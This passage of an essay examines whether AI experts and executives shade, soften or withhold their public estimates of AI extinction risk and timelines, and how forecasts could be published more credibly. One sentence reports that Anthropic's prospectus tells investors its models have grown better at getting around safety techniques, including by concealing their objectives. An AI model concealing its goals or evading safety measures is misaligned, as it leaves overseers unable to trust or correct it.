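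The models also assume that people eventually learn the truth, which happens with timelines but hardly at all with estimates of extinction risk. In the Morris example, a listener who never learns the truth goes on thinking there is a 54% chance that the speaker who said "high" is honest, so the speaker loses the chance to raise that to 65% by being right. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's theory, forecasters want their evidence to look close to the truth, so the theory fits timelines much better than estimates of extinction risk. Its basic version also assumes that forecasts don't change the outcome, which may be false for AI.

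A bigger problem is that Morris's biased advisers all lean the same way, whereas in AI some people have reasons to give high estimates and others low ones. Suppose that 15% of speakers always say "high", another 15% always say "low", and the remaining 70% report honestly. Whichever message the listener hears, the chance that the speaker is an advocate is still 30%. If an honest speaker says "high" and proves right, the listener's trust in them now rises from 70% to 79%. As Morris points out, honest speakers then no longer have a reason to shade their reports.

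This solution works only when there are two possible messages. With a wider range, Morris expects honest advisers to move toward the middle to avoid looking like either kind of advocate. AI forecasters can choose any probability from 0% to 100%, so someone who believes 40% might say 15%, and someone who believes 0.1% might say 2%. Another reader who replied to Sempere suspected that people often say 5% when they mean only that they can't rule a catastrophe out. A cluster of estimates around 5% would fit Morris's prediction, but it could also form because people like round numbers.

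An audience may suspect one side more than the other. An investor who has heard many warnings he considers hype may distrust only high estimates, while a safety researcher who has heard many companies play down risks may distrust only low ones. A forecaster speaking to just one of them faces something like Morris's original game. If she speaks to both in public, any number she gives may make one of them trust her less.

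Morris also assumes that the listener can't commit to rewarding accurate advice, for example with a scoring rule, which rates forecasts by how close they come to the outcome. His honest advisers care about good decisions but don't object to lying in itself. Many people do object, which may be why most senders in the red-ball experiment by Thaler and colleagues didn't inflate their numbers even when it paid to do so. Morris accepts that advisers who value truth for its own sake would be more likely to stay truthful. So an incentive to shade estimates isn't enough to show that AI experts do it. Showing that would take evidence that their published estimates differ from the ones they hold.

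## What experts publish, soften and keep back

Honest forecasters can have reasons to shade their estimates, but there are few cases where both an expert's public estimate and a different private one are known. The clearest case is Geoffrey Hinton's, and the reason he gave for the difference was unrelated to being seen as an advocate.

### Hinton's two numbers

In June 2024 METR published a recording of a question-and-answer session with Hinton. About 38 minutes in, he said his own estimate of the existential risk from AI was more than 50%. "I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less," he said. He thought 10% to 20% was plausible after considering the opinions of everybody he knew.

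Hinton can honestly give both numbers. The first comes from his own reasoning, and the second also takes into account that well-informed people disagree with him. Someone whose thermometer shows 30°C while four friends' show 20°C has good reason to doubt his own. If Hinton's colleagues put the risk at 5% on average, an answer of 15% would give about 22% of the weight to his own reasoning and 78% to theirs.

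If that is what he meant, 10% to 20% is his real estimate. He might also have said this if he still believed the higher number but didn't like to stand out. But he gave the higher number on camera, which suggests he wasn't trying to hide it.

Experts can mislead readers even when they defer to each other honestly. Suppose one expert's own reasoning leads her to an estimate of 50%, while four others each arrive at 10%. Each publishes the midpoint between their own figure and the average of the other four, so the first expert publishes 30% and the others 15%. The average is still 18%, but the gap between the highest and lowest estimates has shrunk from 40 points to 15, so the experts seem to agree much more than they do. A reader who discounts the 30% because the other four disagree repeats an adjustment the first expert has already made.

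In March 2023, while he still worked at Google, Hinton declined to give a number for the chance of AI wiping out humanity. *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*, a forum post, transcribes the CBS interview in which he was asked for one. He laughed and put it "somewhere between, um, naught percent and 100 percent", then called it "not inconceivable" and said he would go no further. The post's author thought Hinton might have had a number but not wanted to state it on the record. Hinton might equally have had no number yet, since he had only recently cut his estimate of the time until general-purpose AI from 20–50 years to 20 years or less.

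People who quote Hinton choose between his numbers. If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, gives only his "more than 50 percent". It correctly labels this his personal estimate but doesn't mention that he usually gives a lower one. The Conversation gives only his 10% to 20%, as the chance of extinction within three decades. The host of a podcast, *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton warns that We're Creating 'Alien Beings'*, took the same range to mean that Hinton has no more idea than anyone else. Hinton has explained his reasoning in public, but he can still come across as a pessimist, a moderate or an agnostic, depending on which source people read.

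### Leaving out the number or the date

Some people who talk about AI risk avoid giving a single probability. In 2023, an interviewer offered a guess of more than 10% and less than 90%, and Jan Leike, who now helps lead alignment research at Anthropic, replied that he would probably give that range too. The range is too wide to reveal much about his view. Paul Christiano published several probabilities the same year, including 20% that most humans die within ten years of building powerful AI and 46% that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in that time. Anyone who reads his whole list can see which outcome each number refers to and is less likely to misquote him.

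Others leave the number out because they think it takes over the conversation. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) complains that people in AI safety get lost arguing over whether the chance of AI killing everyone is above 90% or "only" about 25%. He describes an elected official who asks how bad things look and gets a hesitant answer because the expert is worrying about which camp is right. Soares would prefer the expert to say that companies are trying to build superintelligence with very little idea of what they are doing, a claim both camps accept. One critic doubted that arguments over the number explain much, and thought that AI safety researchers hurt their message far more because many of them work at AI companies.

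An expert who takes this advice withholds her estimate but still shows her alarm. Listeners who think percentages are for campaigners might see her less as one, but those who want to know how worried she is learn less from "reckless" than they would from "25%".

Private timelines are harder to document because an expert who succeeds in keeping one private leaves no public evidence of it. Not everyone who keeps a date private is worried about encouraging a race to build AI. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky declined to turn his intuitions about the date into probabilities because he feared the probabilities would be worse than the intuitions, not because he worried about how people would react to them.

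Soares reports a timeline that an elected official shared privately at a dinner. Soares had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest of them suggested that future AI might help Iran work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping everyone out was a greater worry, and that this could start in as little as three years. Soares doesn't name the official and says he isn't free to share all the details, so nobody can check whether the official has said the same in public.

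When experts withhold forecasts, the published ones could greatly misrepresent expert opinion even if every published date is sincere. Suppose that 40 of 100 experts expect superhuman AI within five years and 60 expect it later. If half of the first group keep quiet to avoid encouraging a race, and a tenth of the second group keep quiet for other reasons, the public hears from 20 people with short timelines and 54 with long ones. Short timelines then make up 27% of published forecasts instead of 40%. But people who expect superhuman AI soon may also feel the most urgency to speak, which would make short timelines overrepresented, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

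### Job forecasts before the share offerings

Company leaders leave a better record, because journalists quote them and can compare what they say with what they said a year earlier. In May 2025 Dario Amodei predicted in an interview with Axios (*Behind the Curtain*, 2025) that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10% to 20% within one to five years. He also told AI companies and the government to stop "sugar-coating" what was coming. He repeated the jobs forecast in January 2026, at Davos and in a long essay whose language Fortune (2026) found slightly starker than before.

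*Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs apocalypse prophecies* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that both men had softened their predictions by May 2026. Altman called himself "pretty wrong" about the economic effects of AI. He had expected it to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then. Amodei now said that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will do the other 10% and become about ten times as productive. Their companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public that year.

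Altman and Amodei changed their forecasts by different amounts. Altman admitted a mistake about the past but said the risk he had warned of might still happen. His earlier forecast was also milder than "apocalypse" suggests, since in 2025 he said that many jobs would go away but that people had always been good at finding new things to do. Rogelberg describes Amodei's original forecast as covering half of all white-collar jobs, when it covered half of the entry-level ones, and this makes Amodei's reversal look bigger than it was.

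Amodei's new remark is consistent with his old forecast. If every worker produces ten times as much, a company needs the same number of workers only if its customers want ten times as much. If they want five times as much, it needs half as many workers. Amodei had moved his emphasis from the jobs that might disappear to the work that might expand, but both outcomes can follow from the same view of what AI will be able to do. The day after Rogelberg's article came out, Axios ran the headline *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026), so the two companies did not seem to have settled on the same reassuring message.

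The job figures could innocently explain why they softened. Rogelberg cites the Yale Budget Lab, which had found no significant change since late 2022 in how long people in the jobs most exposed to AI stayed unemployed. According to Axios, Stanford researchers found that the rise in unemployment since 2023 was mostly in the sectors *least* exposed to AI, and job openings for software engineers were up more than 18% in a year. But technology companies had laid off more than 115,000 people by May, almost as many as in all of 2025. Still, an honest forecaster who had expected large losses by 2026 could reasonably have become less worried.

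Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* (2026) points instead to the timing of the milder forecasts, which came just before the expected share offerings and during a surge of public hostility to AI. Steve Dowling, who co-hosts a podcast about corporate communication, told Axios that executives were now speaking to several audiences at once and that what they said was "part fundraising".

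The timing is weak evidence of a financial motive. Suppose an executive with shares to sell would soften a gloomy job forecast 80% of the time, and one who cared only about the data would soften it 60% of the time, given how the job figures turned out. A listener who began at 50% should then put the chance of a financial motive at 57%. Investors may not want a milder forecast, since a company whose AI can do half of all entry-level office work has an enormous market. A few months later, people accused Anthropic of using alarming forecasts to sell the same shares. The share offering has therefore been used to explain both milder and more alarming forecasts, so neither kind can be used to test for a financial motive.

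### What the law allows before an offering

US securities law gives executives another reason to watch their words. Section 5(c) of the Securities Act generally bans offers to sell shares before a company files a registration statement, and regulators can treat a public remark as an offer if it seems designed to stir up demand. According to Securities Law Blog's *Corporate Communications During the Public Offering Process; Avoid Gun Jumping* (2014), remarks in the 30 days before filing are especially risky, and lawyers generally discourage press interviews then. Restrictions continue after filing until the regulator lets the sale go ahead. A company that breaks the rules may be sued or have to postpone its offering. Securities Lawyer 101 (2026) warns that a company can also be liable for inaccurate or incomplete statements that never went through its legal checks.

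These rules could explain why an executive goes quiet or a lawyer crosses out a startling percentage. They don't explain the interviews of May 2026 very well, because a cautious lawyer would have advised Altman and Amodei not to discuss their industry's future at all, whether optimistically or pessimistically. The rules also didn't stop Amodei from publishing his essay on pacing AI development in September, even though Anthropic had submitted preliminary paperwork by June.

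Warnings about catastrophe didn't soften the way job forecasts did. Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, while its chief executive was warning of an existential threat (AP, *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that about 94 of its roughly 300 pages cover risks to the business. In the prospectus, Anthropic warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people inside the company share this concern. It also tells investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophe.

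Anthropic's prospectus mentions extinction, even though the document is meant to sell shares. This tells us less about the company's candor, because a company that warns investors about a danger is harder to sue if the danger materializes, which gives lawyers a reason to include frightening possibilities. They have less reason to include a probability, and "could pose" is compatible with any figure from one in a million to Amodei's own 10% to 25%. In another passage, quoted in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), Anthropic writes that advanced AI could pose such risks "if not developed and deployed responsibly", which makes the danger depend on what Anthropic says it is good at.

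Anthropic also told investors that its warnings could cost it money. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the filing lists "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" as possible results of the company's position on safety. That gives Anthropic a documented motive to soften its warnings. But on November 19, the day its shares began trading, Amodei still talked about the risks to humanity and promised not to give in to business or political pressure.

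### The case for saying it bluntly

Some people in AI safety think their colleagues hold back far too much. In their 2023 essay *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Connor Leahy, then head of the AI company Conjecture, and a co-author named Gabe criticize people who privately think all progress toward AGI should stop but publicly support weaker measures. They say these people fear losing influence if they take an extreme position. The essay's main example is responsible scaling policies, in which companies promise stronger safeguards as their AI becomes more dangerous. Leahy and Gabe argue that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, even if every sentence is true.

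They also argue that silence makes it harder for everyone else to be honest. When they called for a halt, people told them that they were a minority even within AI safety, and they blame that impression on colleagues who agreed with them only in private. This is Loury's account of self-censorship, given by people who feel it harms them. They want prominent organizations to announce together that progress should stop and that otherwise there is "more than a 10% chance we will all die". Leahy himself put the risk above 90% a year later. That estimate is consistent with the proposed wording, but he chose a threshold that many people could sign.

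The most popular reply objected to the word "lying". The commenter thought that hiding a belief can be misleading or even dishonest, but that most people wouldn't call it a lie, and that the essay used the word to put its opponents on the defensive. Supporting a second-best policy isn't dishonest. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it has a better chance of passing, as long as she doesn't deny wanting $20. Another reader complained that people often dismiss unpopular views by criticizing their style, and that this reply had drawn far more support than any discussion of whether the charge was true.

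Leahy and Gabe's evidence is a series of private conversations, mostly with people they don't name. They do name Christiano, whose silence they call the loudest. But he had published his estimates of 20% and 46% in April of the same year, so he was hardly hiding how large he thought the risk was. They wanted him to call publicly for a stop. Most of the essay's complaints concern policies, which experts can be guarded about even when they publish their probabilities.

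Soares makes a friendlier version of the case. He thinks listeners pick up on embarrassment, so an expert who mentions extinction as if it were shameful teaches them to treat it that way. He also thinks softened warnings arouse suspicion. His example is SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to say much more plainly that AI could cause human extinction. When politicians such as Ted Cruz and JD Vance attacked AI regulation, they warned of losing to China and of protecting big companies from competition. Soares concludes that they hadn't understood the danger the bill was meant to address, and that a bill asking for annual reports about a threat to everyone's life would naturally seem fishy.

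If Soares is right, forecasters who tone down a warning to avoid looking like advocates will sometimes look more like them, because listeners notice that the stated worry doesn't match the effort and look for a hidden motive. One of the vetoed bill's drafters concluded instead that the bill was slightly too controversial and might have passed if it had been weaker. Soares acknowledges that they could both interpret the veto to fit what they already believed.

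His other evidence comes from asking people to endorse his and Yudkowsky's book, which says bluntly that superintelligence would kill everyone. Of seven national security professionals they approached, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. So blunt claims don't always repel serious people. However, most of the AI workers and elected officials they approached declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who had praised the book in private had endorsed it publicly. That is evidence of withholding, though of endorsements rather than probabilities.

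In reply to Soares, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research agreed that people shouldn't sound ashamed, but warned against presenting a belief as obvious when listeners don't find it obvious, because they may feel the speaker takes them for idiots. Another respondent argued that politicians had become more receptive mainly because AI had improved, and that a stronger SB 1047 would have been easier to attack. Soares accepted that he had probably expected a blunter bill to be less likely to pass, but thought it would have done more for the public debate.

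A more awkward objection came from someone who puts the risk at about 25%. The writer argued that, at that level, a movement to stop AI could make many possible futures much worse, so he or she could not honestly say "this is ridiculous and should stop" without explaining what kind of stop. An expert who sounds hesitant may really be unsure. Soares asks people to say what they believe, and for many of them that will include a lot of doubt.

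### Comparing anonymous surveys with famous names

If experts lower their estimates to avoid looking like alarmists, they should give higher numbers anonymously than in public. The figures at first seem to show the opposite. In the anonymous 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median AI researcher gave extinction or similar disempowerment a 5% chance. Seven of the scientists and engineers quoted in If Anyone Builds It give a single figure for a comparable catastrophe, and their median is about 50%.

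The researchers quoted on the page are an unusual group. All of them signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and the page supports a book that argues that the danger is real. A different editor could have quoted more skeptical experts. When The Conversation asked five named experts whether AI poses an existential risk, three said no. Yann LeCun has put the probability below 0.01%.

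If worried researchers are more likely to speak publicly, this can hide the fact that they understate their estimates when they do. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 researchers believe the risk is 50% and the other 900 believe it is 5%. An anonymous survey would find an average of 9.5%. Suppose also that half of the worried researchers speak publicly but lower their figure to 30% to sound reasonable, while only nine of the others speak, giving their actual figure of 5%. The average public estimate is then about 26%, nearly three times the anonymous one, even though every worried researcher who spoke gave a lower figure than they believed. Someone who compared the two averages would wrongly conclude that researchers exaggerate in public.

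The same gap could arise if nobody shaded their estimates, or if public figures exaggerated. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need the same people's anonymous and public estimates of the same event, made at about the same time. Even then, some experts might copy their public answer into the anonymous form, as economic forecasters often seem to do.

### Erring on the side of least drama

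Climate scientists have been accused of alarmism for much longer than AI forecasters, and enough time has passed to check their earlier predictions. In *Climate Change Prediction: Erring on the Side of Least Drama?* (2013), Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued that the scientists had mostly understated the problem. They reviewed studies that compared earlier projections with what had happened, and found that the United Nations' climate panel had underestimated important effects of warming more often than it had overestimated them.

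One of their cases is the West Antarctic ice sheet. In 2007 the panel projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimeters by the end of the century. The range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice into the sea, because scientists couldn't yet model it well. The panel said so openly, but many readers saw only the range.

Brysse and colleagues suggest that the cause is science's own values, such as restraint, skepticism and moderation. Scientists expect to need stronger evidence for a dramatic claim than for a dull one, so dramatic findings take longer to reach an official report. This can happen even when no one is worried about public reaction, though accusations of alarmism presumably make it worse.

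Zeke Hausfather and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, checked 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched the warming that followed, and 14 did after the researchers corrected for differences between assumed and actual emissions and other influences on the climate. They found no systematic tendency to overestimate or underestimate warming. So least drama may describe how scientists handled ice sheets, where the physics was poorly understood, better than how they handled global temperature.

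An underestimate doesn't reveal the scientists' motive. A model that leaves out fast-flowing ice will predict too little sea level rise even if the scientists who built it are eager to report dramatic results. Researchers can learn more about the motive by studying how scientists decided what to include, but it is tempting to pick the cases that turned out worse than expected.

AI researchers share the norm of restraint, and superintelligence is much less well understood than ice, so the same caution could easily affect their estimates. But this is an argument from analogy. Brysse and colleagues compared past predictions with what happened, and in AI only timelines can be checked that way. Even then, a forecaster who predicted a milestone too late may have been surprised by how fast the technology advanced, rather than reluctant to give an earlier date.

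### How to measure withholding

An experiment could avoid the problem of selection. Researchers would ask a large group of AI experts to estimate the same precisely defined risk, and would tell a random half that their names and estimates would appear online. Because the split is random, a difference between the two averages would come from publicity, not from who chooses to speak publicly. If 20% of the anonymous group and 50% of the named group declined to answer, publicity would have kept about 30% of the experts from answering.

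Even an anonymous expert may fear that someone will trace her answer back to her, especially if she works at an AI company. Survey researchers have an old method for such questions, in which each expert secretly flips a coin. If it lands heads, she answers "yes" whatever the truth is, and if it lands tails, she honestly answers the question "Do you think the risk is higher than you have said in public?" A "yes" doesn't reveal what any one expert thinks, because it may be due to the coin. If 130 of 200 experts say yes, about 100 of those answers are due to the coin, and the other 30 come from the roughly 100 experts who had to answer honestly. About 30% of experts would then be understating their estimates in public, with a margin of error of around 13 percentage points.

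No published study of AI experts appears to have used either method. Either would show how many experts hold back, but not why. Researchers could add a second question on whether the experts feared looking like campaigners, feared their employer, wanted to avoid a race or, like Hinton, thought their colleagues might be right.

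## Ways to publish estimates that keep them apart from advocacy

Some critics want AI experts to stop giving probabilities of extinction in public. Others would keep the numbers but change how experts produce and present them, so that listeners have less reason to guess at a motive.

### Whether to give a number at all

The academics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments shouldn't rely on such estimates. There are no past cases from which to calculate the risk. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a huge asteroid impact from physics and the frequency of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its regulation will develop. Forecasters therefore have to rely on their own judgment, which a skeptic might trust if the forecasters had a good record.

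A forecaster's track record barely shows whether they exaggerate tiny risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an estimate below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. If they answered different questions, each would have to make around a hundred million forecasts before the better one had a 95% chance of scoring higher under a common scoring method. Answering the same questions would reduce that to roughly a hundred thousand each, which is still more than any human forecaster answers.

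Narayanan and Kapoor also think a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification, and that an expert's estimate of 10% doesn't provide one. People don't agree on what the numbers mean, either. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%.

One reader replied that the estimates could be too low as well as too high. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably *increase* the risk of extinction, which is also a forecast about an event with no past cases. They discuss only reasons the estimates might be too high, because they think the people who want restrictions carry the burden of proof. That may be a sensible rule for a legislator, but someone who just wants to know how large the risk is would be choosing which errors to look for based on the policy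 under debate.

Hubinger's post brought the dispute to a wider audience. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, accepts that AI poses serious risks and that experts should warn people, but objects that a percentage from Anthropic's head of alignment science sounds like an expert measurement. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and thinks that averaging many hunches only produces another hunch. These estimates are also easy to garble. Her article changes Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "by 2030".

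Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, wants serious conversations about how to keep AI from killing everyone, but doubts that trading estimates is a good way to start them. He notes that people also make forecasts to pass the time, get attention or build a reputation. He retells the story of an astrologer whom King Louis XI of France planned to execute. When asked to predict his own death, the astrologer said he would die three days before the king, which gave the king a reason to keep him alive.

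An estimate can be accurate and still address the wrong question. Harford describes a maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but never asked what kind of machine would supply it. The forecast may have been right, but it didn't prepare the company for laptops and game consoles.

Yudkowsky expects extinction if anyone builds superintelligence, yet he dislikes p(doom). *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* quotes his complaint that he spent two decades telling people to stop trading made-up timelines at parties, and they then invented p(doom) and traded that instead. He would rather ask what minimum policy would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction.

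Asking people which policy would be sufficient to prevent extinction would show much more about how they think the danger works than asking them for a probability. But the question doesn't specify who would carry out the policy, which could be one country's regulators or every government on Earth. Answering would still require probabilities, because no policy makes extinction impossible, and people would have to agree on how much remaining risk counts as "sufficient". Anyone who answers has also recommended a policy, so the question can't help a forecaster who wants to avoid sounding like an advocate.

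### What a rough number reveals

Defenders of p(doom) agree that arguing over 30% versus 70% is pointless. They use it to identify much larger disagreements. In one debate, the physicist Max Tegmark put his p(doom) above 90% and the policy writer Dean Ball put his below 0.1%. If both had said only that they took the risk seriously, the audience would have had trouble seeing why they wanted such different laws.

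The defenders also say that people's policy views often follow from their numbers. This is often true, but one skeptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration thought that a 1% risk justified the same policies as a 25% risk. Asking for a number also reveals when people who sound cheerful at work privately think that everyone will probably die. Without a number, they may call the risk "high", which is also what a climate scientist would say about climate change.

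A common worry is that people use risk estimates to decide whom to ignore. Someone at 50% may dismiss anyone at 0.1% as uninformed, and be dismissed in turn as a cultist. The estimates were supposed to start a conversation, but each side then hears mostly from people who already agree. Asking people what has changed their minds is one way around this. A lifelong pessimist who has dropped from 99% to 90% still sounds hopeless, but he has learned something that cut his odds of disaster by a factor of 11, and an optimist might want to know what it was.

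### Saying what one wants

The simplest remedy is for forecasters to state their preferences next to their forecasts. A listener who already knows what a forecaster wants has little reason to infer it from the number. But in Stavrova's third study, people still slightly doubted a party supporter's commitment when he predicted defeat, so stating a preference probably removes most, but not all, of the suspicion.

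The mathematician Timothy Gowers discloses his background and motives at length in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). He tells readers that he used to worry about climate change instead, that he had avoided thinking about extinction because it might oblige him to act, and that he had joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute. He says he isn't trying to persuade anyone of a particular position, but that he hopes to nudge a few people toward taking the problem seriously. Admitting that hope makes the rest more believable, because a campaigner has little to gain by disclosing an agenda.

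For the same reason, an AI researcher who wants a pause might do better to say so than to insist that her estimate is neutral. In the experiment with the fictional climate scientist, he usually lost little credibility by openly backing a policy. The AI researcher could also say how low her estimate would have to fall before she changed her mind about the pause. If she thinks the risk is 10% and would want a pause even at 1%, she has little reason to inflate her estimate, but if her threshold is 9%, listeners should check her reasoning more carefully. No one seems to have tested whether listeners make this distinction.

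### Forecasts that depend on a policy

A single p(doom) combines how dangerous AI is with how people will respond to it. Suppose two experts both put the risk at 12% and both think governments have a 20% chance of halting AI development. One thinks a halt would cut the risk from 14% to 4%, and the other thinks it would cut the risk from 12.5% to 10%. People who hear only "12%" will assume the experts agree. If the experts publish separate estimates for a world with a halt and a world without one, people can see how much each expects a halt to reduce the risk. They still can't tell whether either expert supports a halt, because that also depends on its downsides.

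Researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland published estimates of this kind in 2026. They asked 272 experts about 24 types of AI risk over five years, both if nobody acts to reduce them and if people adopt practical safeguards. According to the University of Queensland (2026), the experts thought that if nobody acted, 18 of the 24 risks were each more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe, such as over a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. News coverage sometimes leaves out these conditions. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opens with a one-in-five chance of dangerous AI weapons or mass harm and doesn't mention whether people act to prevent it.

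"If nobody acts" is also hard to define. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay compared AI with an asteroid, whose path astronomers can calculate by assuming people leave it alone. AI has no such starting point, because people have to build it, and companies try to make it controllable anyway to sell it.

A subtler problem is that governments don't adopt policies at random. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) points out that if Democrats tend to win elections during a bad economy, the economy may well be worse after they win even if they do it no harm. The same could happen with AI, because governments are most likely to halt development after something goes badly wrong. Here is an invented forecast in which a halt always cuts the risk in half.

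| What happens | Chance | Chance of a halt | Risk without a halt | Risk with a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An alarming accident | 20% | 80% | 30% | 15% |
| No such accident | 80% | 10% | 4% | 2% |

In this example, most halts follow an accident, which is a sign that AI is dangerous. So the forecaster's honest estimate of the chance of catastrophe is about 11% if governments halt development and about 5% if they don't. A listener would conclude that she thinks a halt makes catastrophe more likely and probably opposes one, when she thinks a halt makes it less likely.

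She can avoid this by giving one figure for if an accident happens and another for if it doesn't. Real cases involve many such factors, and ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a person to forecast. Alexander suggests AI systems could do it. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing how well they can do it using a strategy game, *Freeciv*, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

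Conditional forecasts may increase suspicion that the forecaster is advocating a policy. "The risk is 14% without a halt and 4% with one" sounds more like a plea for a halt than "The risk is 12%" does. But a listener who suspects advocacy can then dispute the specific claim that a halt would prevent most of the danger.

### Reasons and ranges

Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to explain clearly how they reached each forecast they publish, so that policymakers can judge whether the reasons are good enough. Readers who can check the reasons don't have to guess at the forecaster's motive. Similarly, in Morris's model, advisers who can prove what they know have no reason to slant their advice.

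Few people will read the reasons in full, because they can be very long. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analyzed 1.7 million words of explanations from participants in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks the same experts for forecasts repeatedly over three years. Publishing reasons can also expose how thin they are, which listeners need to know even if it embarrasses the forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor read the explanations from an earlier forecasting tournament and found much the same speculation that everyone else engages in, such as the idea that AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and kill everyone by accident.

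Ranges help correct a false impression of precision. In that tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, but a quarter of them said 0.25% or less and another quarter said 12% or more. This spread reflects disagreement between experts, which is different from each expert's own uncertainty. Murphy and colleagues found that the two each accounted for about half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts. Readers of a headline like "experts put the risk between 0.25% and 12%" can't tell whether the experts are unsure or are confident and disagree.

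Governments can also plan without settling on a probability. *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (Aldane, 2026) describes five plausible AI futures that the UK's Government Office for Science wrote so that officials can test their plans against them. If a policy works well in all five, it matters less which risk estimate is right. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly favor policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. A reader who thought uncertainty could support either side asked whether those policies should also be worthwhile if the risk is high.

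### Tournaments and panels

Scoring makes exaggeration costly. The Brier score, a standard method, penalizes a forecaster by the square of the gap between her probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If she believes 10% and says 10%, her expected penalty is

(0.1 × 0.9²) + (0.9 × 0.1²) = 0.09

If she says 20% to alarm people, it rises to

(0.1 × 0.8²) + (0.9 × 0.2²) = 0.10

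A forecaster who chooses her numbers for effect will score worse over many forecasts than she would have with her real estimates, so a good score is some evidence that a forecaster isn't doing this.

Nobody can score an extinction forecast this way. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute instead rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. This works if the best way to guess what others will say is to think hard about the right answer. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it is, because there is so little evidence. They also expect participants in any future tournament to copy the published results of this one, which would make forecasters agree more without making them more accurate.

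Panels can ask about smaller disasters, which people would survive and could check against the forecasts. In the mid-2026 survey by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 70% for the median superforecaster and 35% for the public. Exact definitions make such forecasts checkable, though they can exclude events that seem relevant. The experts also gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count as restricting a release because Anthropic had already released them.

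Panel members also give their estimates because they were asked, so listeners can't infer anything from the decision to speak. In the earlier example about regulation, a listener who heard an expert volunteer "10% or more" put the chance that she wanted regulation at 86%. If a panel had asked all 1,000 experts, 400 of the 500 who gave that answer would want regulation, or 80%. The panel weakens the inference only a little, because most of it comes from the link between what experts believe and what they want.

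Some panels also protect members from pressure by other members. The MIT and Queensland researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasoning and then revise their answers. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* says this limits pressure to conform.

Neutral forecasters aren't necessarily accurate. Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been only a little too optimistic. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous problems in mathematics, that year. AI had solved one by November. Listeners who ignored everyone with a financial stake would have been left with the worst forecasts of AI progress. These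 comparisons don't show who is right about extinction.

### Betting on it

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount, such as $1, if an event happens. If a contract costs 30 cents, traders collectively think the event is about 30% likely. A campaigner who pushed the price up to 60 cents for publicity would tend to lose money to better-informed traders. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. Overall, events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but the forecasts were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

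A market can't price the risk of extinction. Traders would pay nothing for a contract that pays $1 if everyone dies, even if they all thought extinction was 50% likely, because nobody would be alive to collect. A contract that pays $1 if humanity survives would be worth about $1 whatever the risk, because it pays out in every future in which its owner could spend the money.

Traders can bet on smaller AI disasters or AI milestones, but a referee must be able to verify the event, which tends to make the question less interesting. On the forecasting website Metaculus, more than 1,300 people together gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined parity as performance on graduate-level exams.

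### Forecasts from people who disagree

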